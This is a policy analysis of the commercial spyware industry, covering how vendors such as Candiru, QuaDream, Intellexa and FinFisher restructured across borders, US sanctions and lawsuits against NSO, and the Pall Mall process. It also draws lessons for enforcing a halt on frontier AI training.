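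Even a careful examination of a phone can seldom clear a government suspected of hacking it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab found signs of infection in December 2025 and January 2026 but could not rule out other infections. A phone with no signs of infection would give a state little assurance that a rival was complying.

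Investigators also have no right of access. They depended on Mansoor to forward his messages, on WhatsApp to disclose an attack on its own product and on Al Jazeera to share its logs. All of them had reasons to cooperate, because they were victims or wanted to protect their users. A government that had broken an agreement would have no such reason, and violating an agreement to stop training AI models might leave no victim with a phone to examine. The evidence also arrives late. The attacks on Al Jazeera began in 2024, but the public did not learn how they worked until October 2026.

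### Which findings led to action

Technology companies have usually acted fastest, because they can repair their own products without a government's consent, but a repair protects only the users who install it. Citizen Lab believed that Apple had already fixed the flaw used against the Serbian student in an earlier version of its software, so the phone was presumably out of date. In the advertising case, Google and IAB Europe, an industry association, had listed Discover-Tech as an approved vendor. After the researchers showed them the evidence, Google cut off the company's access to its advertising systems, and IAB Europe suspended it from its vendor list. Politicians in Europe and the United States criticised the use of advertising to deliver spyware.

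Governments have responded less consistently. The United States blacklisted NSO and Candiru in 2021. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry after the Pegasus Project. Citizen Lab later found that someone had used Pegasus to hack Stelios Kouloglou while he was serving on the committee, which could have given the attackers access to its confidential documents.

In India, the Supreme Court appointed a technical committee, which examined 29 phones and found malicious software on five but could not establish that it was Pegasus. The chief justice said the government had not cooperated. Pakistan rejected Amnesty's finding that someone had sent a Predator link to a human rights lawyer from Balochistan, saying there was "not an iota of truth" in it. Amnesty had based the finding on how the server behaved and the form of the link. That is reasonable evidence of an attempted Predator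 attack, but Pakistan's denial was about who was responsible, and the link could not show that.

SMEX sees no indication that all this work has led governments to use spyware less often. Candiru's history supports that view. Citizen Lab exposed the company in July 2021 and the United States blacklisted it that November, yet its spyware was on computers at Al Jazeera three years later.

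## 2013 to 2026: spyware vendors that moved or split across borders

Candiru had changed its legal name four times by the time the United States blacklisted it in November 2021. According to *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), by Roberts, Herr and colleagues, the company had used the names DF Associates, Grindavik Solutions and Taveta before becoming Saito Tech, while its corporate structure stayed the same. The US listing also covered the associated names.

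The easiest way around a national export control is to sell under another company's name. If a vendor's own licensing authority would refuse a sale to a foreign police force, the vendor could have a subsidiary in a second country sign the contract, or sell to an independent reseller there. Sending the software to the second country is itself an export, so this works only if officials at home approve what looks like a harmless sale or never hear of it, and if officials in the second country ask little about where the software goes next. If engineers in the second country write the software, the home authority may have no export to license. The vendor's staff can also resign and start a new company abroad, taking their experience and contacts with them. Roberts and colleagues, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, use the term "jurisdiction hopping" for building a business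 across borders in these ways.

### The Mythical Beasts data

Roberts and colleagues mapped the market by starting with vendors that Amnesty, Citizen Lab, the Carnegie Endowment and journalists had exposed. They then searched company registries and commercial databases for each vendor's owners, subsidiaries, investors and suppliers. They included a vendor if it advertised spyware, if the press or civil-society researchers described it as selling spyware, or if leaks or court records showed that it sold spyware. At least two open sources had to identify each entry.

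The result was 435 entities in 42 countries, active at some time between 1992 and 2023. Of these, 179 are individual people, 95 are investors and only 49 are vendors. Companies and people connected with Israeli vendors make up 43.9% of the total, the Italian cluster 13.6% and the Indian cluster 7.8%. Founders of vendors and suppliers were each involved in 2.2 companies on average. Former employees of NSO Group, for example, helped found two other Israeli vendors, QuaDream and Interionet.

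An update by Graham, Roberts and Bansal (2025), also titled *Mythical Beasts*, raised the count to 561 entities in 46 countries. Only 43 of the 130 additions dated from 2024, and most of the rest were older entities that the researchers had previously missed, so the increase of more than a quarter overstates the market's growth that year. The researchers also counted an entity as active in 2024 unless they found evidence that it had closed.

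The most revealing additions were ten companies that resold or brokered spyware in Mexico, where intermediaries supplied NSO's Pegasus to government buyers. This group had operated since at least 2011, yet the first edition had identified only two resellers worldwide. The Mexican companies became known largely through leaks and through documents that later Mexican governments released. Other countries may have just as many resellers but no such documents to identify them.

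Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold looked at these intermediaries more closely in another *Mythical Beasts* brief in March 2026. They interviewed and held roundtables with people who run hacking companies, study them or arrange sales between them. The brief distinguishes brokers from resellers. A broker typically buys a single exploit from a researcher and sells it to a government, a vendor or another broker. A reseller obtains the rights to a finished product and may repackage it with training and technical support. In *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports Graham's comment that such deals often depend on reputation and word of mouth, which leaves outsiders little to trace.

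Participants said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price of an exploit. An exploit that a researcher sells for $1 million would cost between $1.33 million and $1.52 million after three brokers. The percentage is anecdotal and applies only to exploits. Resellers of complete spyware systems can add much more in cash terms. MATIC, which resold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau, added nearly $1.5 million. Roberts and colleagues conclude that intermediaries spread hacking tools to new countries but also price out some smaller states and agencies.

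### QuaDream and its reseller in Cyprus

QuaDream made Reign, spyware for iPhones, and sold it abroad through a Cypriot company, InReach. The arrangement is unusually well documented because the two companies took a dispute to court in Cyprus. Citizen Lab's *Sweet QuaDreams* (2023) reconstructs the arrangement from the case file and company registers.

1. In July 2017, a woman who at some point held shares in QuaDream asked a Facebook group for start-ups to put her in touch with an expert on "indirect" exporting. She went on to manage InReach's finances.
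2. On 31 August, a holding company called Cycotech opened in Cyprus. Its only shareholder was an Israeli businessman living in the United States. InReach followed in September, with Cycotech as its sole owner.
3. About three months after the Facebook message, QuaDream and InReach signed a "consortium agreement". QuaDream later told the court that InReach's sole purpose was to promote its products outside Israel.
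4. InReach offered Reign to foreign customers. Its sales presentation, which the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained, described the spyware as InReach's own. Haaretz also found that QuaDream had served Saudi Arabia, according to the extract in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Secretive Israeli cyber firm selling spy-tech to Saudi Arabia*.
5. The relationship broke down in 2020, and the lawsuit brought the agreement into the open.

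The Atlantic Council's 2026 brief states that QuaDream set up InReach to bypass the EU's export controls, which goes further than this evidence allows. Those controls apply in Cyprus, an EU member, so bypassing them would be a strange reason to choose it. Avoiding Israeli oversight is a more plausible motive, but Citizen Lab, which had the court file, says only that the partnership "may have been designed" for that purpose. Citizen Lab also cautions that InReach was not necessarily QuaDream's main or only distributor.

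The ownership matters for licensing. QuaDream held no shares in InReach, so on paper InReach was not its subsidiary. QuaDream claimed in court that it had overseen InReach's money through the finance manager, an arrangement that an official checking the share register would not have discovered.

### A surveillance van for Bangladesh

Intellexa, the maker of Predator, is a group of companies around Tal Dilian, a former Israeli army officer whom the United States later sanctioned. In 2021 and 2022, one of the companies supplied Bangladesh with SpearHead, a van that intercepts communications from nearby devices. Haaretz uncovered most of these connections, and other outlets reported its findings.

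The manufacturer was WiSpear, a Cypriot company later named Passitora, according to registration documents cited by The Daily Star (2025). The buyer was Bangladesh's National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre (NTMC). According to The Daily Star's *Haaretz reports Dhaka bought spy tech from Israeli supplier*, in May 2019 the NTMC first asked for permission to buy such a device directly. On 9 June 2021, a cabinet committee approved buying one for 655.6 million taka from a third company, Toru Group, which official papers described as Swiss.

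Swiss company records contain no Toru Group, but The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that a company of that name existed in the British Virgin Islands and used the Geneva address of a business that helps foreign companies register. Its chief executive was an Israeli citizen, and sources told Haaretz that he had been a middleman in other deals with Dilian, according to The Jerusalem Post. Bangladeshi officials travelled to Greece in October 2021 to train on the van. Export records show that a Passitora SpearHead reached Dhaka in June 2022, The Daily Ittefaq reports.

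Toru was useful to the buyer as well as the seller. Bangladesh bans imports from Israel, and Israeli rules reportedly prohibited sales of this kind to Bangladesh. Because the sale went through Toru, Bangladesh's paperwork named a Swiss supplier. Its army had used a similar arrangement in 2018, when it bought Israeli phone-monitoring equipment through a middleman in Bangkok. The contract listed Hungary as the country of origin, according to Al Jazeera's *Bangladesh bought mass spying equipment from Israeli company* (2021). Bangladesh's home minister did not deny the report about the van and said his ministry had acquired surveillance technology for "lawful" purposes.

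It is unclear which government should have stopped the sale of the van. Israel's government said it had no oversight of such companies, according to Haaretz's sources, as reported by Middle East Eye. Cyprus seemed unwilling to enforce the EU rules that applied there, according to ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists. A Cypriot official told parliament that his ministry had never issued a licence to export spyware, then backtracked under questioning.

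### FinFisher's Bulgarian paperwork

Prosecutors in Munich could search FinFisher's offices, so they learned more about its exports than outside investigators usually can. They allege that after the EU's controls on intrusion software took effect, FinFisher's managers, including the head of finance and the official responsible for export control, decided to keep serving certain customers outside the EU without a licence by processing the exports "on paper" elsewhere. The company's developers stayed in Munich, with support from programmers in Romania, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023).

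WorldECR (2023) reports that at the end of January 2015, the group signed a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey with software, hardware, training and support. The contract named a Bulgarian company as the seller, but prosecutors say the group still ran the whole business from Munich. According to The Local, neither Germany nor Bulgaria licensed the export. In 2017, a fake website offered the spyware FinSpy as a download to members of a Turkish opposition movement.

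A sale from Bulgaria needed a licence just as a sale from Germany did, so the Bulgarian company could only make FinFisher's sales harder to notice. *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations*, published by ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organisation that worked on the case, states that Germany had not licensed any surveillance software since 2015, yet current versions of FinSpy kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey.

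Four campaign groups filed complaints about FinFisher in 2019. Investigators searched offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020, and prosecutors seized the FinFisher companies' accounts. FinFisher filed for insolvency in March 2022, according to ECCHR. Prosecutors charged four managers in May 2023, more than eight years after the contract with Turkey. GFF, a German civil-rights group, says complicated transnational company structures had made such prosecutions difficult. The charges remain allegations, but the investigation put FinFisher out of business because German prosecutors could still reach its managers, offices and money.

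### Did export controls cause the moves?

In 2021, Israel cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools. This should be a cleaner test because it changed the rules for a whole national industry at once, but there is little evidence on where people and companies went afterwards. Tech Newsday's *Commercial spyware-maker QuaDream to close, say reports* (2023), citing Haaretz, says QuaDream lost entire teams to competitors while Israel restricted sales under American pressure. This shows that engineers changed employers, but not that they left the country.

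QuaDream wound down in April 2023, days after Citizen Lab and Microsoft exposed it. The Munk School, which houses Citizen Lab, cites industry sources who blamed the exposure, a lack of sales and Israeli regulation. These causes are hard to separate, because a vendor allowed to sell to fewer countries will probably sell less.

The table sets the better-known changes beside the events that preceded them.

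| Change | What came before it | Likely role of export controls |
|---|---|---|
| FinFisher's contract names a Bulgarian seller, 2015 | The EU's new controls take effect | Strong, if the prosecutors are right |
| Hacking Team stays in Italy after 2016 | Italy revokes its export licence | A control, but no move |
| InReach opens in Cyprus, 2017 | A shareholder asks about "indirect" exporting | Plausible; QuaDream may also have wanted European customers |
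| The Israeli vendor Equus becomes MerlinX, 2017–18 | Google exposes its spyware and customers leave | None apparent |
| Dilian moves from Cyprus to Greece | A press interview causes a scandal and a privacy investigation | None apparent |
| Toru sells a van to Bangladesh, 2021 | Bangladesh bans Israeli goods and Israel reportedly bars the sale | Partial; the buyer's own ban also mattered |

Dilian moved from Cyprus to Greece after a Forbes report on his van embarrassed the Cypriot government. Authorities dropped the allegations against him but fined WiSpear about €1 million for taking data from the devices of people passing through Larnaca airport, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh buys Israeli advanced spy tech*. The move was not an escape from export controls, which Cyprus had applied leniently. Greece applies the same EU export rules, so moving there gave him no legal advantage under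 them, though he may have expected Greek officials to apply them gently.

Hacking Team remained an Italian company after losing its export licence in 2016, which makes it the best counterexample to the idea that tighter controls drive vendors abroad. Its investors were mainly Italian, and it advertised its products as made in Italy. A Swiss-based investor later bought the company and renamed it Memento Labs.

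The Mythical Beasts dataset records where companies registered and when they changed their names, but not why, so it cannot show how common each motive is. Roberts and colleagues note that a foreign branch may offer access to the EU market as well as more forgiving laws, and that holding companies can bring tax advantages. Ordinary technology companies open foreign offices for the same reasons. To isolate the effect of a control, a researcher would have to compare how often spyware vendors and similar software companies opened foreign branches before and after it took effect, but the dataset has no such comparison group.

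The dataset also has gaps for some of the places a vendor might move to. Graham and colleagues found that public registries in Israel, India, the British Virgin Islands, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico give little or no information. The dataset excludes tools that governments build for themselves and does not cover how customers use spyware. It is therefore good evidence that the industry can work around a national rule, but weak evidence of how often a rule has made a company move.

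### The argument from spyware to AI models

In July 2026, the Atlantic Council published a commentary that used the Mythical Beasts findings to criticise American policy on frontier AI models. It argues that restrictions on named companies and countries stay fixed while businesses restructure to get around them.

In its main example, the Chinese technology groups Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had obtained AI services from OpenAI and Google through subsidiaries in Singapore, according to the Financial Times. The Pentagon has put all three on a list of firms that probably have ties to China's military. That list restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing, and according to the commentary, export law on AI did not extend restrictions on a parent company to its subsidiaries. A Chinese company could therefore legally get access through Singapore that the United States might have wanted to deny.

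The commentary also raises distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. If this accusation by a competitor is accurate, Alibaba could get what it wanted through accounts that hid who was using them, without a foreign subsidiary.

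The commentary overstates the spyware evidence. It says vendors "systematically" set up foreign subsidiaries specifically to bypass restrictions, and gives QuaDream as an example. The 2024 report found that several vendors had built such structures and listed escape from regulation as one possible benefit. InReach was also not formally a subsidiary of QuaDream. The Singapore example does not depend on this evidence and still shows that a rule about parent companies can miss their subsidiaries.

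The comparison is also inexact, because FinFisher and QuaDream disguised the seller, while in Singapore the sellers stayed in the United States and the buyers used companies in another country. The American government can still give OpenAI and Google orders, and the companies can close a customer's account, as OpenAI did in June when it suspended Alibaba-affiliated users over suspected distillation. A spyware vendor may have less control after a sale. The chief executive of Memento Labs said a customer had misused an outdated version of the company's malware, according to the 2026 brief by Roberts and colleagues.

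The commentary's remedies suit this problem of access better than they suit a limit on building models. It recommends that AI companies and their resellers disclose their owners and customers, that officials track key individuals as well as company names, that the United States screen American investment in offensive AI abroad, and that allies adopt matching rules. Ownership disclosure would have exposed the link between Alibaba and its Singapore subsidiary. It would have helped less with InReach, whose registered owner was a separate company, or with thousands of accounts under false names.

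### What an AI developer could move during a halt

Wassenaar members control transfers, so FinFisher could allegedly leave its programmers in Munich and change only the name on the contract. If a halt banned the training of more capable AI models, a developer could not avoid it by moving its legal seat to Singapore while still training in an American data centre. It would have to move the training too, which is much harder, but it would also have a stronger reason to move than a vendor that had lost some of its customers.

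An AI developer could move some of what it needs abroad quickly. A model's weights are files, which an employee can copy to a foreign server or carry out on a few drives. Lawyers can register a company in another country within days or weeks, and researchers can follow over the next few months if a government will give them visas. A state could ban the export of weights and forbid its citizens to work on prohibited training abroad, but it would have to discover violations. The Munich prosecutors began their investigation only after outsiders filed a complaint.

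The physical equipment for training is much harder to move. A large data centre needs land, cooling and a connection to a power supply big enough for a city, which often take years to arrange. The most advanced chips come from a few manufacturers, so the states where those manufacturers are based can restrict new supplies. A developer could ship chips it already owns, but moving tens of thousands of them would be difficult to hide, and it couldn't use them until another site was ready.

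However, a developer does not need to move a data centre if it can rent one. The risk of relocation therefore depends heavily on how much suitable computing power already exists in countries outside the agreement, and on whether its owners would accept the work. Member states could limit the risk by controlling chip exports before the halt began and by forbidding their companies to rent foreign capacity for banned training. They would have much less influence over a country with its own developers, chips and electricity, which could continue training without anyone relocating.

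Existing models would be harder to contain than new ones. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a group that took the weights abroad could use the model to find and exploit software flaws even in a country with no large data centre. A halt on training would not prevent this, so the weights would need a separate control.

If the halt lasted only a few months, states that had stayed out would have little time to build large data centres for developers who wanted to leave, but over several years they could build them and recruit researchers whose work had become illegal at home.

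## 2021 to 2026: sanctions, purchasing bans and lawsuits against spyware vendors

In October 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its interim rule on intrusion software. Two weeks later, it put NSO Group and Candiru on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) also named a Russian company, Positive Technologies, and a consultancy in Singapore. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *US government adds four entities* describes the rule and the listings as part of the same Biden administration effort against the use of digital tools for repression. Unlike the rule, which applied to particular tools, the listings applied to particular companies, even when they wanted to buy something harmless.

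In 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO Group and Candiru to its Entity List, on evidence that they had developed spyware and supplied it to foreign governments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List*, 2021). Because they were listing named companies, officials did not need a definition that covered Pegasus but not Metasploit, the problem that had defeated the 2015 draft rule. They also did not need consent from Russia or any other Wassenaar member. *Recent Additions to Entity List Part of Broader U.S. Effort Targeting Spyware* (Capito, Van Grack and Wren, 2021) describes the listings as part of an accelerating campaign against companies that provide cyber services to certain foreign governments, especially where human rights are at stake.

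### What each penalty does

Before the listing, an American manufacturer could generally sell an ordinary server to a private company in Israel without a licence from BIS. It now needs one if the buyer is NSO, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). Exporters also can no longer use licence exceptions for sales to the listed companies. Only shipments already in transit on 4 November could continue under the old terms.

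NSO said it was "dismayed" and argued that its work helped the United States by preventing terrorism and crime, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Blacklists Pegasus Spyware Producer*. An Entity List entry restricts what Americans can send to a company, but does not stop them from buying its products or the company itself. OCCRP's description of the listing as a ban on further trade is therefore too broad.

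The White House's *Executive Order 14093*, a separate measure that President Biden signed on 27 March 2023, bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Spy Games* (2023) notes that the order does not cover spyware the government makes itself, does not mention state or local police, and lets an agency buy a commercial product if the agency itself determines that the risks are not significant.

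Biden also led an agreement with other democracies to counter the misuse of spyware, according to the NPR report *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (KUNR, 2026). The agreement was a joint statement, so it was not legally binding. The United States also used visa bans, which keep individuals out of the country. An advantage of visa bans over company listings is that they still apply to a founder who leaves one vendor and starts another.

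Treasury sanctions are the most severe of these penalties. They freeze property under US jurisdiction and generally bar Americans from dealing with the people or companies named. In March 2024, the Treasury sanctioned the Intellexa Consortium, which it accused of using Predator to spy on American officials, journalists and policy experts. The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes the consortium as a complex web of holding companies and vendors, so a penalty on one company would have left others free to trade.

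### WhatsApp's case against NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 for misusing WhatsApp's systems to infect users' phones with Pegasus. NSO claimed a form of immunity because its customers were governments. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in 2023, which let the case proceed, and a court found NSO liable in late 2024 (Clubic, *Spyware Pegasus*, 2026). In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages.

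In October 2025, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found the punitive damages excessive and cut them by about 98%, but she permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). NSO had warned that such an order could put it out of business (Singh, 2026, *Meta declares war on Israeli spyware firm*), but it had an obvious reason to exaggerate and was still in business a year later. NSO appealed against the injunction, and twelve civil-rights organisations filed briefs opposing the appeal in May 2026. There seems to have been no ruling by October 2026.

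In June 2026, WhatsApp asked Judge Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) says that WhatsApp had disrupted NSO-linked attempts to trick people into clicking malicious links and removed test accounts and groups that NSO created. WhatsApp's evidence in court came entirely from one Meta security engineer, Andrew Blaich. He said he had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO testing in their registration, devices and connections to servers that NSO was known to control.

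WhatsApp would not explain in detail how Blaich had found the accounts, since spyware companies could use the explanation to avoid detection. On 16 October 2026, Judge Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" of a violation, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). She said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. *NSO Avoids Contempt As WhatsApp Says It's Still Hacking* (Dreid, 2026) reports that she also ruled against WhatsApp because the injunction forbade NSO to create new accounts but was not specific enough to forbid the use of accounts it already had.

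Natalia Krapiva of Access Now objected that forcing companies to disclose their detection methods would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her worry is reasonable. Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in September 2024 because continuing risked exposing security information. But a judge can hardly punish a company on evidence it has no fair chance to challenge. Courts can partly resolve this conflict by showing sensitive evidence only to the other side's lawyers. A state that used secret intelligence to accuse a rival of breaking an AI agreement would face the same conflict, and might have no court to manage it.

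Individual victims have had less success than WhatsApp in American courts. On 30 September 2026, a federal court in California dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation. *Judge Axes Salvadoran Journalists' NSO Spying Suit* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that the journalists had not adequately alleged that NSO did anything wrongful in California. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* says they will appeal. WhatsApp had a stronger position because it is an American company and NSO had abused its own systems. Meta reports that in 2026 a Greek court became the first to convict spyware executives of a crime.

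### How much the penalties hurt

The best evidence that the Entity List hurt Candiru is that the company paid for lobbying to get off it. *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes lobbying records showing that Candiru used the law firm Arent Fox between 2021 and 2024 to seek removal and to obtain items under American export controls. It hired a second lobbying firm for the same purposes in 2022. Candiru would have had little reason to keep paying if it could easily have replaced American goods.

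In April 2025, the American firm Integrity Partners acquired Candiru for $30 million. The Israeli outlet Calcalist reported that the purpose was to "bypass US sanctions". If so, the deal had not worked by April 2026, when Candiru was still on the Entity List. The sale may be a sign of financial trouble, but the price alone does not show how much the listing had reduced the company's value.

Candiru kept operating after the listing, as the later attacks on Al Jazeera showed. Its change of name to Saito Tech is weak evidence that it tried to evade the listing, because the change came first.

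The wider market did not collapse either. In April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and intrusion tools that could be used against British devices. The number might have been higher without the penalties, but this can't be known. The listing's effects on NSO are also hard to separate from those of WhatsApp's lawsuit and the Pegasus Project, which damaged the company's reputation a few months before the listing.

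### The Paragon contract

In 2024, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary for an unspecified product. The Biden administration quickly put the contract on hold while it reviewed whether the deal complied with the 2023 order. Late that year, the American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon, planning to merge it with the cybersecurity company REDLattice. The Trump administration lifted the hold in August 2025.

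The Italian scandal over Paragon's spyware, Graphite, came to light between the two decisions. The new officials could have argued that Paragon now had an American owner and had cut off its Italian customers. Under the same order, the previous administration had paused the purchase that the new one allowed.

On 1 April 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote to members of Congress that he had approved spyware for investigations of foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) presents the letter as the first indication that ICE was using Graphite, but KUNR notes that Lyons did not name the tool.

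The Paragon contract had already ended by then. A federal procurement notice lists 20 January as the closing date, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said in May that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner. The department would not say whether agents could still get Paragon's tools through a third party or whether they used another vendor. In July, Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, was still asking ICE to explain the purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

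Lyons also certified that ICE's use of the tool complied with the 2023 order. The order was therefore still in force in April 2026, and there has been no sign of a repeal since. It still requires an agency head to sign a decision, which gives Congress someone to question. But neither Congress nor the public has been shown which product he judged safe, or why.

### Lifted sanctions, new owners and lobbyists

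Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR that American pressure on the spyware industry had reached a "high-water mark" under Biden and was starting to weaken. In December 2025, the Trump administration lifted Treasury sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. NSO hired a close ally of Trump as chairman and lobbied the administration. NSO also said in autumn 2025 that American investors had acquired it, although KUNR describes the current position as unclear.

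Some vendors had sought influence in Washington well before Trump returned to office. Paragon paid the firm Holland & Knight at least $380,000 between 2023 and 2025, about a fifth of the value of its ICE contract. The investment firm AE Industrial spent $1.1 million on all its lobbying in 2025, and the share that concerned spyware is unknown. The French company Nexa hired Hogan Lovells in 2022 to respond after more than a dozen Democratic lawmakers called for sanctions on it and three other companies. Nexa says it never designed or sold spyware.

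These sums do not show that lobbying caused the reversals. Panagiotopoulos points out that most of the filings fall under a law that does not require lobbyists to disclose specific meetings. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a payment to a decision. Paragon was already paying Holland & Knight in the year the Biden administration paused Paragon's contract, and Candiru paid for help over several years but stayed on the list. The change of president explains what happened in 2025 at least as well.

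### What a large buyer can do alone

The United States was able to penalise foreign vendors without a treaty, a shared definition or other countries' votes because the vendors wanted American goods, investment and customers. In 2019, while developing Graphite, Paragon hired WestExec Advisors, a consultancy co-founded by the future secretary of state Antony Blinken, to advise on its ethical commitments and its approach to the American and European markets. By favouring careful vendors, the 2023 order arguably gives the others a reason to be careful, but the Italian case suggests that this improves vendors' promises more reliably than their customers' conduct.

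The purchasing rule proved easier to relax than the Entity List. BIS could remove NSO or Candiru only by a public decision, whereas ICE could go ahead under the existing order by judging the risk acceptable. A limit that works this way is weak, because the agency that judges the risk also wants the product. This does not explain the Intellexa removals, since there is no public sign that American agencies wanted Predator. Those removals show only that a president can also withdraw penalties on companies and people his government does not buy from.

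Lawmakers were still pushing for blacklisting in September 2026, when they asked the commerce secretary to list Appin, an Indian hacking-for-hire company, Techdirt reports. But the government's own demand for hacking is also growing. A month earlier, Trump had authorised vetted American companies to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations, according to *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs* (Edwards, 2026). Those companies will presumably need to build or buy intrusion tools.

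## 2024 to 2025: the Pall Mall declaration and the code for states

The United States has more power than most governments to penalise spyware vendors on its own. In February 2024, Britain and France tried a different approach, inviting states, companies and civil society groups to Lancaster House in London to discuss how everyone in the market should behave.

### Why Britain and France chose a voluntary forum

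Jonathan Ellison, a director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had explained the government's reasons a few months earlier in *The Global Fight Against Commercial Spyware*, a panel discussion at the London think tank Chatham House. At least 80 states had bought commercial hacking tools over the previous decade. He worried most that advanced capabilities, once limited to a few states, were becoming available to anyone who could pay. He considered export control only part of the answer, because software crosses borders without inspection. He also wanted to avoid hindering penetration testers and researchers who study flaws, as critics had said the 2015 American draft would. He hoped a broad coalition could agree on shared norms of acceptable conduct.

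A ban on spyware had little chance. A UN special rapporteur had called for a moratorium, but James Shires, a Chatham House researcher on the same panel, thought one was unlikely as long as states wanted the tools and companies could profit from selling them. A forum open only to governments willing to give up spyware would have excluded many of the buyers whose conduct Britain and France hoped to change.

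The companies at Lancaster House included Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose products are attacked by spyware, and Luta Security, whose founder had helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions for researchers. The published list of participants does not include any of the spyware vendors that investigators had exposed, or Citizen Lab and Amnesty, which had done much of that work.

### What the declaration said

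The participants recognised that many intrusion tools have legitimate uses. They declared that nobody should use the tools in ways that threaten human rights or the stability of cyberspace, in breach of international law, or without proper safeguards. They also adopted four "pillars" to guide later work: accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. They promised little beyond further talks and a second conference in France in 2025.

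Herpig and Paulus (2024), in *The Pall Mall Process on Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, compare the 2024 declaration unfavourably with a 2023 statement in which Britain, France and nine other governments committed themselves to "robust guardrails and procedures" for their own use of spyware and to preventing exports to likely abusers. They conclude that the organisers gave up substance to attract more supporters. It was also unclear what counted as support, because the British government called the declaration an agreement "signed by participants", while the text lists only the states and organisations "represented".

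### Defining a market

An annex to the declaration describes commercial cyber intrusion capabilities (CCICs) as "tools and services made available by cyber intrusion companies", along with similar high-end capabilities that other companies develop. A cyber intrusion company is a business that offers "off-the-shelf" products or services for penetrating or interfering with computer systems. Wassenaar members had defined intrusion software by its technical function, whereas these definitions depend largely on who supplies a capability and how. They cover:

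- access-as-a-service, in which a supplier provides a way into a computer system;
- malware-as-a-service, in which it develops and maintains malicious programs for a customer to use;
- hacking-as-a-service, in which a company provides the break-in itself, while the customer usually chooses the targets and receives the information;
- hackers for hire, who are unaffiliated people or groups using their own tools;
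- the trade in zero-day flaws and exploits;
- spyware.

This reaches parts of the market that the Wassenaar entries don't cover. A hacker for hire may export a politician's stolen emails but no software, and a broker can sell an exploit that the Wassenaar list deliberately leaves out. The annex also handles defensive work more simply, by excluding security testing done with the computer owner's consent and defensive bug bounties, without trying to describe how their code differs from an attacker's.

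The drafters could use loose wording because the declaration had no legal consequences. They called the definitions "not exhaustive nor definitive", and a licensing officer would struggle to apply them. Participants at an interim meeting in November 2024 still wanted agreed definitions, according to *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The 2025 code defined irresponsible use and proliferation, but not commercial cyber intrusion capabilities (CCICs). It also listed penetration testing as a legitimate use of CCICs, although the declaration had excluded consensual testing from hacking-as-a-service. Governments thus agreed that such testing was acceptable without settling whether it was part of the market they were discussing.

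The biggest omission is intrusion tools that governments build for themselves. The Pall Mall Process covers an intelligence agency's purchase of spyware and its use against a journalist, but not the same program if the agency's own engineers write it, although international law applies in both cases. Herpig and Paulus add that the 2024 wording seems to exclude free tools such as Metasploit and published exploits for known flaws, as well as Cobalt Strike, a testing product that criminals often misuse. They accept that a narrower scope made agreement easier, but see little technical reason for it because attackers use all of these tools.

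Herpig and Paulus also asked whether "commercially available" covered companies such as NSO Group that sell only to governments. The 2025 code largely settles the question, because several of its practices concern companies that sell to governments.

A definition based on the market would apply unevenly to AI. The phrase "similar high-end capabilities" might cover a company that sold access to a model capable of breaking into computers, even if the company had built the model for ordinary programming. The definition would probably exclude a free open-weight model, as it does Metasploit, and a model that a government trained for its own hackers. The code's preface warns that AI is likely to make intrusion tools more available and harder to regulate, but none of the code's practices deals with AI models.

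### How the code was written

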